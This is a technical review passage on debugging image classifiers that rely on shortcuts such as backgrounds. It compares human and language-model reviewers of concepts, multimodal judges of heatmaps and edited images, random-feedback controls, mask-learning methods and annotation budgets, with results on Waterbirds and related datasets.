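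### People and GPT-3.5-turbo as reviewers

Enouen and Galhotra had six computer science graduate students review two kinds of model. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model uses a short list of concepts written as text, while PIP-Net learns roughly 100 to 200 concepts and displays them as image patches. The tasks were Waterbirds and MetaShift. In MetaShift, the model has to tell cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors.

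They then gave the text concepts to GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model already old when they published in 2025. They also used it on CelebA's blond-hair task. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the model with text concepts, and the last column gives standard deviations.

| Task | Reviewer | Uncorrected | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Reweighting only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
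| Waterbirds | People | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 55.6% | 51.9% ± 16.2 |
| Waterbirds | GPT-3.5-turbo | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 61.9% | 58.3% ± 6.0 |
| MetaShift | People | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 87.3% | 89.3% ± 1.3 |
| MetaShift | GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 87.5% ± 2.8 |
| CelebA | GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 53.3% | 51.3% ± 3.9 |

Deleting concepts without further training lowered worst-group accuracy in every row. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that a model with so few concepts had relied on the shortcut instead of the useful ones, so little remained once the shortcut was gone. PIP-Net has far more concepts, and removal alone raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.9% to 74.4%. Ordinary retraining after removal did not reliably help, since the training data still favoured the shortcut.

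CBDebug improved the result in every row, but some are still poor. The 51.3% on CelebA is about what guessing between two classes would achieve, and average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. GPT-3.5-turbo also reviewed concepts for a model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. After correction, the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, rose from 39.3% to 58.0%, where 50% is chance.

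The retraining procedure and the choice of model mattered at least as much as the reviewer. Reweighting without blending gave higher average and worst-group accuracy than the full method on Waterbirds and CelebA, though the full method did better on MetaShift. PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 71.9% before any correction, well above the best corrected result for text concepts, and it reached 79.4% with human marks and CBDebug.

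#### Why the comparison does not favour the language model

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 58.3% with GPT-3.5-turbo's marks and 51.9% with the students' marks. This is weak evidence that the language model is the better reviewer, because the 6.4-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 7.5 points. The students' figure averages six sessions with a spread of 16.2 points, and the model's averages three with a spread of 6.0 points. On MetaShift, people did better by 1.8 points.

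The reviewers also worked from different instructions. The students read an example about wolves and snow and were asked to mark text concepts that seemed irrelevant or non-causal. GPT-3.5-turbo was given a definition of a spurious concept as one that is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label because of dataset bias. A person had therefore already made the difficult decision about what counts as spurious, and the model only had to apply it, for example by judging whether "beach" is part of a bird.

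Without such a rule, a language model may give the opposite answer, as when Elisha and colleagues' model suggested "water" for a duck.

The students' vaguer instructions may also explain some of their disagreement. On Waterbirds they agreed on only about half of the text concepts, but on 97.9% of image patches. A patch of bamboo is clearly not part of a bird, whereas a word such as "greenness" could describe feathers or leaves. GPT-3.5-turbo ran on a setting that makes its answers repeatable, but not necessarily correct. It also rejected more concepts on average than the students did. A fair comparison would give people the same written definition that the model got.

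The definition would reject useful context, such as habitat when it is relevant to the task. It would also keep a shortcut that is part of the object, such as the size of a follicle. A newer language model would probably apply the definition more accurately, but both problems would remain.

Automation saves little time on a single model with a short list of concepts. It is more useful when there are many models to review or hundreds of concepts in each. Even then, the best use of an expert's time is probably to write the concept definitions and check borderline cases.

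#### When the name of a concept is wrong

A language model that reads only a concept's name relies on that name being accurate. In 2026, Bender and colleagues found a case where the names would have misled it. They used concept directions with automatically generated names to study a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. They generated pairs of images with and without each direction's change to see what the direction did.

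The direction named "bin" changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. The one named "tracks" responded to a central view down a receding track, not to rails in general. From the names alone, a reviewer could easily have rejected "bin" and misunderstood "tracks". After seeing the images, the reviewer treated the track view as a shortcut, and one round of correction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. A multimodal model could review the same image pairs, but only if it judges images reliably.

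### Annotators that share the shortcut

Vision-language models learned from photographs in which birds also tend to appear near water and feeders. An annotator that relies on the same cue as the classifier will approve the fault it should correct. *SpurLens* measures how strongly multimodal language models rely on such cues, using this procedure:

1. GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
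2. An object detector scores every image for each cue.
3. The program selects the 50 or 100 images with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
4. The model under test answers yes or no, in three wordings, to the question of whether the object is in the image.
5. The program compares the share of "yes" answers with and without the cue, and keeps the cue with the largest gap.

The table shows averages over object categories in COCO. In the last two columns the object was absent, so every "yes" was an error.

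| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All five models missed more objects when the usual surroundings were absent, and reported more nonexistent objects when they were present. A bird feeder was the cue most likely to make LLaVA report a nonexistent bird. Because the procedure keeps only the strongest cue for each object, the differences in error rates overstate the effect of a typical cue. The models are also small or inexpensive, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. Scale alone may not remove the problem, though. *Scaling Vision-Language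 Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) argues this about models that match images with text, such as CLIP.

Better prompts gave mixed results. On another set of images, naming the strongest cue in the prompt lowered Qwen2-VL's rate of false reports when the cue was present from 9.5% to 4.8%, but the gap in recognising real objects grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points. Asking for a description of the image first cut false reports further, to 4.0%, but the model recognised only 82.3% of objects in images without the cue, down from 91.9%.

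Part of the bias comes from the image encoder. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output, without a language model, had an average gap of about 6 points, close to Qwen2-VL's. Rewording the question can't restore information the encoder didn't encode.

These errors are dangerous for retraining because they concentrate in the groups that need correction. Suppose an annotator misses the bird in half of the 56 Waterbirds images that show a waterbird on land, and makes no other mistakes. It would be wrong on 28 of 4,795 images, or 0.6%, and a random sample of 100 images would probably contain none of these errors. If the developer used the resulting maps as object masks, training would discourage the network from using the bird in images where the background suggests the wrong class.

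The developer should therefore check annotations separately for each combination of class and background. At four seconds per image, checking all 56 waterbirds on land takes under four minutes. Waterbirds-100 has no images of waterbirds on land, so the developer needs photographs from elsewhere for that check.

Using a general word for the object in the prompt, instead of the class name, can also reduce the risk when the class name suggests a background. For Waterbirds, a map for "a photo of a waterbird" could reasonably include the water, so "a photo of a bird", which is true of every image, is safer.

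### Models as judges of explanations

No published experiment appears to have used a multimodal model's judgments of a classifier's heatmaps to retrain the classifier. The closest evidence is about how well models judge explanations in general. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025), language models and people rated explanations of an iris flower classifier. The researchers concluded that the language models could apply subjective criteria but were not yet ready to replace people.

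More recent evidence suggests that plausible explanations can mislead multimodal models when they judge answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to accept or reject answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs. They showed each answer both alone and with an explanation that supported it.

| Average over 14 models | Answer alone | With a plain explanation |
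|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the models more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong, but did not clearly change their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase in acceptance. The effect was much stronger in the open models. Two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without.

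Heatmaps differ from written explanations, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, a model asked to judge a heatmap should be shown the image and the map without a written argument for the prediction. This is especially important when the prediction is correct but made for the wrong reason, because a plausible justification is easy to write.

### Models as judges of edited images

Researchers have used multimodal models to judge edited images for retraining. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a method that finds possible shortcuts by comparing the images a classifier gets wrong with those it gets confidently right. A vision-language model captions both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses about context, dropping any that describe the object itself. CBDebug uses much the same exclusion rule.

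An image editor then changes the suspected feature, for example by replacing the background. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, checks whether the edit preserved the object. The classifier trains on the accepted edits with the original images' labels. The table compares these generated edits with exact edits from the tools used to build the datasets, where those exist.

| Worst-group accuracy | Uncorrected | Generated edits | Exact edits |
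|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds with a watermark as a further shortcut | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| UrbanCars: background and nearby object | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one version: location | 55.1% | 73.2% | – |
| CelebA: gender | 44.8% | 42.8% | – |

The method works without human annotation on most of these datasets, but much less well than with exact edits. At most 0.3% of the accepted edits damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% changed the background from one type to the other. The judge needs to check that the shortcut changed as well as that the object is intact, because an edit can preserve the bird but replace one lake with another.

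The automatic check did a different kind of harm on CelebA. In one run, it discarded the edit that changed gender, the real shortcut, and kept one that changed beards. In the other two runs, it discarded every edit.

The choice of judge also matters. Alavi tested another method in which a network learned to propose its own edits, and it often painted over the object. CLIP still accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. *SpurLens* found a similar weakness after removing the parts of COCO images that showed the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the images with a strong cue, compared with 15.1% of those without one.

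#### How many wrong verdicts training can tolerate

Alavi measured the effect of wrong labels by pasting the wrong kind of bird into some images while keeping the old label. On Waterbirds with a watermark, training on images with edited backgrounds gave 93.4% worst-group accuracy. When 5% of the edits contained the wrong bird, this accuracy fell to 63.4%. The classifier could still use the watermark, and the wrong labels made the bird less predictive.

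In a simplified linear model with equal-sized classes and one shortcut left uncorrected, the highest tolerable share of such edits is

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

where *p* is how often the real feature agrees with the label, and *ρ* is how often the remaining shortcut does. If *p* is 0.99 and *ρ* is 0.90, the limit is 9%. If *ρ* is 0.95, it falls to 4%. When the edits cover every shortcut, 0.5 takes the place of *ρ* and the limit rises to 50%.

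These limits were too high for the bird photographs, where only about a fifth of the images show waterbirds. Adjusting for that imbalance, Alavi calculated limits of 3% with only the background edited and 21% with both shortcuts edited, which matched where accuracy broke down. Alavi derived this adjustment after seeing the original prediction fail, so it still needs to be tested on other data.

A person can quickly check a judge against such a limit. If 50 randomly chosen accepted edits contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%. That is low enough when the edits cover both shortcuts, but not when they cover only one. To get the bound below 3%, a person would have to check 99 edits and find no errors, which takes about seven minutes at four seconds each. A person should do this check because a model similar to the judge may accept the same bad edits.

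## Testing whether the feedback caused the improvement

A comparison model with the same further training and tuning, without the feedback, rules out some other causes of a better score, but not the extra loss term. That term keeps the model from fitting the labels as closely, which can raise worst-group accuracy even if the model learned nothing from the marks. The easiest way to check for this is to retrain with marks that carry no information.

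### Random and irrelevant feedback

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this check on visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers written questions about images. A common shortcut is to answer from the wording of the question. If most yes/no questions in the training data have the answer "no", a model can score well by answering "no" without using the image. Their test data, from the VQA-CPv2 dataset, has a different mix of answers, so this shortcut fails.

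"A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA" retested two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, which train a network to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider important. It then replaced the human importance scores with random numbers or with irrelevant scores (one minus the human score).

| Feedback | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
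| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of feedback were not statistically significant. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to between 65% and 75%. "No" was the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so anything that weakened the model's bias towards "no" helped. Shrestha and colleagues got a similar gain without any marks. On 1% of the training examples, they added a loss that pushed the score for every answer towards zero, and test accuracy rose to 48.9%.

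A later paper, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), qualifies this result by arguing that the training cues in this field were often poor. On another dataset, matching marked areas to objects by position gave 5.4 "relevant" objects per question, while matching by meaning gave 2.6, so more than half of the objects in the first count were irrelevant. If the human cues are that noisy, their tie with random cues is weak evidence of what good cues could do.

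*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) introduced a method that does benefit from correct marks. It trains the network to answer correctly when only the marked objects are visible, to be uncertain when only unmarked ones are, and to base its explanations on the marked objects. The table shows accuracy on questions with a shifted mix of answers. The masks for the synthetic scenes came with the dataset, while people marked the photographs.

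| Training | Synthetic scenes, exact masks | Photographs, marks from people |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 28.8% |
| Labels only, with random objects hidden | 39.1% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3% | 27.5% |
| VisFIS, correct marks | 43.8% | 31.2% |

How much the marks appear to help depends on the control. Exact masks beat random marks by 10.5 points, but random marks did worse than no marks. Compared with the best run without marks, exact masks added 4.7 points and marks from people added 1.9. A developer should report the gain over the best control. Most of the earlier methods that Ying and colleagues tested did not beat the runs without marks.

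*Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025) compares correct targets with deliberately misleading ones in networks that locate the tip of a crack in metal. The correct targets highlight the stress field that theory predicts around the tip, and the misleading ones highlight corners of the image. Over ten networks each, the average loss was 0.67 with two versions of the correct target, 0.70 and 0.72 with the misleading ones, and 0.72 with no guidance.

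Talies and colleagues measured how often a network marked exactly one crack tip on data from a different experiment. Training with one version of the correct target raised this rate from 86% to 94%, but the other version lowered it to 67%, below the rates for both misleading targets. Only one of the two versions therefore supports their conclusion that physical guidance makes networks more robust.

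Two studies from 2026 used eye tracking as feedback. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked in 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting and searching images. A large model turned the recordings into worked examples for training a smaller vision-language model. Using every point where a person's gaze rested gave 55.9% accuracy, about the same as using gaze recorded on other images (55.8%) and well below using no gaze (64.2%). Letting the large model choose which points to use gave 65.3%, but after reinforcement learning this version and the one without gaze both reached 68.8%.

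Gaze helped more in Pani, Yuan and colleagues' *GazeAct* (2026), which used it to guide a robot controller's attention. Average success on 18 tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and real gaze worked better than uniform, centred or automatically generated targets.

A developer who has boxes can run a similar control by shuffling them among the images, which takes no annotation time. Photographers tend to centre their subject, so a shuffled box will often still cover part of the bird. If shuffled boxes work as well as real ones, one central box for every image might have been enough. For verdicts on counterfactual images, the equivalent control is the random teacher tested by Bender and colleagues.

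### Methods that use no feedback

Paid annotation also has to beat methods that need only the labels. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, introduced one that learns its own masks. At several depths in the network, a small added module produces a grid of zeros and ones, and only the features under a one reach the classifier. The classification loss trains these modules, and a further loss limits how much of the grid stays open:

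$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = (r-\tau)^2$$

Here *r* is the share of the grid that is open and *τ* is the target share, either 25% or 35% in the Waterbirds experiments. If 60% is open and the target is 35%, the loss is 0.0625. The idea is that a network forced to discard most of the image will keep the features that generalise best.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The ranges cover the settings that Alshami and colleagues report.

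| Network | Waterbirds-100, ordinary | Waterbirds-100, AIM | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 39.6% | 73.6–78.1% | 81.6% | 90.7–92.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.3% | 40.1–52.2% | 71.1% | 76.0–77.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 36.5% | 38.1–38.8% | 77.6% | 82.4% |

On Waterbirds-100, nothing in the training labels would lead the network to keep the bird instead of the background. The tendency to keep the bird may come from ImageNet, on which all three networks were pretrained and whose classes are mostly objects. That could also explain why the gain depends so much on the network.

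For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-100, feedback still has a small lead over AIM. AIM's best setting reached 52.2%, compared with 56.7% for GALS, which needs two sentences, and 56.1% for Rao and colleagues' best result with 48 boxes. But AIM's result had a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so the lead could be due to chance. With ConvNeXt-tiny, AIM reached 78.1%, more than 20 points above both. Alshami and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a ConvNeXt guided by boxes or sentences, so it is unknown whether annotation would improve that result.

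A developer should therefore try AIM and better-tuned weight decay on the network they plan to use before paying for marks. Ghitu and colleagues suspect that better-tuned weight decay produced much of the benefit in earlier studies.

### Behaviour on data without the shortcut

Retraining can make an attribution map look right while the model still relies on the shortcut. Suppose a network's score for "waterbird" depends on how much of the background is blue. The score is 0 below 40% blue, rises to 10 between 40% and 60%, and stays at 10 above that. In the training images, the background is about 10% or 90% blue. The score is flat at both values, so the input gradient on the background is zero, and so is any penalty on that gradient. But changing a landbird's background from a forest to a lake raises its "waterbird" score from 0 to 10.

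Maps from the last layers can also mislead because each cell in the final grid draws on a wide area of the image. The cell over the bird can contain information about the water around it, so the map may highlight the bird even if the network is using the water.

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models with better-placed attribution also generalise better. In one task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and the shortcut was the hospital that took the X-ray. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. In both tasks, the correlation between the shortcut and the condition was reversed in the test data.

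The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance, and the overlap (IoU) between the attribution map and the marked region. "Matched activations" penalises differences between the network's activations for the full image and for a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. GradMask penalises input gradients outside the mask.

| Method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
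|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Training on images with shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Matched activations | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Matched activations gave the best AUC but the worst overlap on pneumonia. AUC and overlap improved together on a synthetic task where the shortcut was a marker in the corner, probably because the marker was separate from the relevant features. Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and the shifts were large.

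Later results also show accuracy and maps changing independently. One AIM setting raised ConvNeXt-tiny's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 from 39.6% to 77.1% but left its EPG score at 57.2%. In the gaze study, the model trained on every gaze point chose much more human-like regions than the model trained on shuffled gaze, but it was no more accurate.

Ying and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that agreement with the correct marks was associated with correct answers when the explanation was faithful, but had almost no relationship with accuracy when it was unfaithful. They counted an explanation as faithful if hiding the highlighted objects changed the prediction and keeping only those objects preserved it.

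They also tested whether such measures can replace data without the shortcut. Across many models, accuracy on ordinary test questions correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted ones. Adding three measures of whether a model was right for the right reasons did not improve the prediction of shifted accuracy. Developers therefore need to test the model where the shortcut fails, by measuring accuracy in each group and by putting the same bird on several backgrounds and counting how often the model's prediction changes.

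### Hidden labels in the validation data

Someone has to choose λ, which layer to guide, and when to stop training. Validation images with the same shortcut as the training images are a poor basis for these choices, so many studies use images in which the shortcut is broken, but don't count them as annotation.

In Viviano and colleagues' heart task, 90% of the 5,542 training images followed the shortcut and about 550 did not. The 2,770 validation images had the correlation reversed, so about 2,490 of them did not follow the training pattern. The researchers used the validation images to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. A hospital with that many counterexamples could simply train on them.

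Tuning can matter more than the marks. Rao and colleagues' 48 boxes raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on its lowest-scoring group by 3 points with one choice of layer and by 16 with another. A validation set in which the background still predicts the label might not show which layer is better.

Labels for the shortcut can also help more than explanations. On ordinary Waterbirds, GALS brought a ResNet-50 to 76.5% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, reached 91.4% with the same type of network. It needs a group label for every training image, but labeling the 4,795 backgrounds as land or water would take only 80 minutes at one second each. However, Group DRO cannot make up for the two groups that have no training images in Waterbirds-100.

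The validation set also needs enough images from the failing group to measure accuracy on that group. Measuring an accuracy of 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 images. Finding 370 images of waterbirds on land would take about two hours. Fewer images may be enough to compare two models if both are tested on the same ones.

AIM needs no marks, but it also has this hidden annotation cost. Alshami and colleagues describe the Waterbirds validation set as balanced across groups, and that balance could have helped them choose the mask sizes and layers.

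The comparison model should be tuned with the same validation images and the same number of settings as the guided model. A second comparison model should be trained on those images instead of tuned on them, for example by retraining only its last layer. If this second model does as well as the guided one, the marks added nothing.

Feedback can help without such data. Ying and colleagues chose their models using questions with the same mix of answers as the training set, and correct marks still helped. Feedback accuracy is another option for counterfactual images.

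### Errors by the annotators

Correcting a model can affect the annotator's judgement. Someone who sees many good explanations early on may start to accept bad ones. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face. They had six seconds to accept the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes.

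In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were correct. Depending on the group, the errors came mostly in the first half, mostly in the second half, or evenly throughout. Participants' boxes covered an average of 76%, 76% and 75% of the face, respectively. The order of the errors made a small difference on difficult images with wrong boxes. People who had seen most of the errors early left their boxes overlapping the wrong position by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

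The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions, with a pretend update to the model in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone, and all three groups covered 78% of the face.

Image difficulty mattered much more than image order. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. When the model's box was already perfect on a difficult image, their final boxes overlapped it by only 67% on average, so people often made correct explanations worse. A developer can shuffle the images with almost no effort, but letting annotators skip unclear images and having a second person annotate a sample again are more important.

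Finding a face requires no expertise, and nobody retrained a model on these corrections. The results may not hold for radiologists or for people reviewing concepts. In Enouen and Galhotra's study, students reviewing concepts agreed on only about half of the Waterbirds terms.

### Why gains from different studies cannot be ranked

The table lists worst-group accuracy from several studies. The last column shows what share of the original errors the correction removed.

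| Study and model | Dataset | Before | After | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enouen and Galhotra, text concepts | Waterbirds | 25.8% | 51.9% | 26.1 | 35% |
| Enouen and Galhotra, PIP-Net | Waterbirds | 71.9% | 79.4% | 7.5 | 27% |
| Rao and colleagues, B-cos | Waterbirds-100 | 43.4% | 56.1% | 12.7 | 22% |
| Petryk and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds-100 | 34.3% | 56.7% | 22.4 | 34% |
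| Alshami and colleagues, ConvNeXt-tiny | Waterbirds-100 | 39.6% | 78.1% | 38.5 | 64% |
| Alshami and colleagues, ConvNeXt-tiny | Waterbirds | 81.6% | 92.7% | 11.1 | 60% |

A model that starts at 25.8% has far more room to improve than one that starts at 71.9%. Text concepts gained more than three times as many points as PIP-Net, yet ended 20 points below PIP-Net's uncorrected score. Comparing the share of errors removed changes the order, but the comparison still isn't fair because the studies used different networks, dataset versions and validation sets. Rao and colleagues' figures are also for waterbirds on land, which was not their model's lowest-scoring group.

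### A comparison at equal annotation time

A fairer test would give each kind of feedback the same annotation time and use the same network, starting weights and training data. The table shows what an hour of annotation would produce on Waterbirds.

| Use of the hour | Seconds per item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | 79 | 45 images |
| Boxes | 7 | 514 images |
| Verdicts on counterfactual images | 4 | 900 pairs |
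| Careful review of concepts | 60 | 60 concepts |
| Search for images that break the shortcut | 1 | 3,600 waterbird photographs, about 180 of them on land |

The last row is an important comparison because those 180 images can go straight into training. The test also needs models that receive no annotation: one given the same further training, one trained with a method such as AIM, and one given a shuffled version of each kind of feedback.

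Researchers should try the same number of settings for every model. They could tune all the models on validation images that share the shortcut, or count the time spent finding better images toward each budget. They should report accuracy for every group, not just the one they expected to do worst.

The test also needs enough runs, each with a new sample of annotated images. Rao and colleagues' results with 48 boxes varied by about six points between runs. With that much variation, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 4.2 points with four runs each and 2.7 points with ten. The test could miss a real advantage of five points with four runs, and would only just detect it with ten. Repeating the comparison with budgets of ten minutes and ten hours would show whether the best choice changes as the budget grows.
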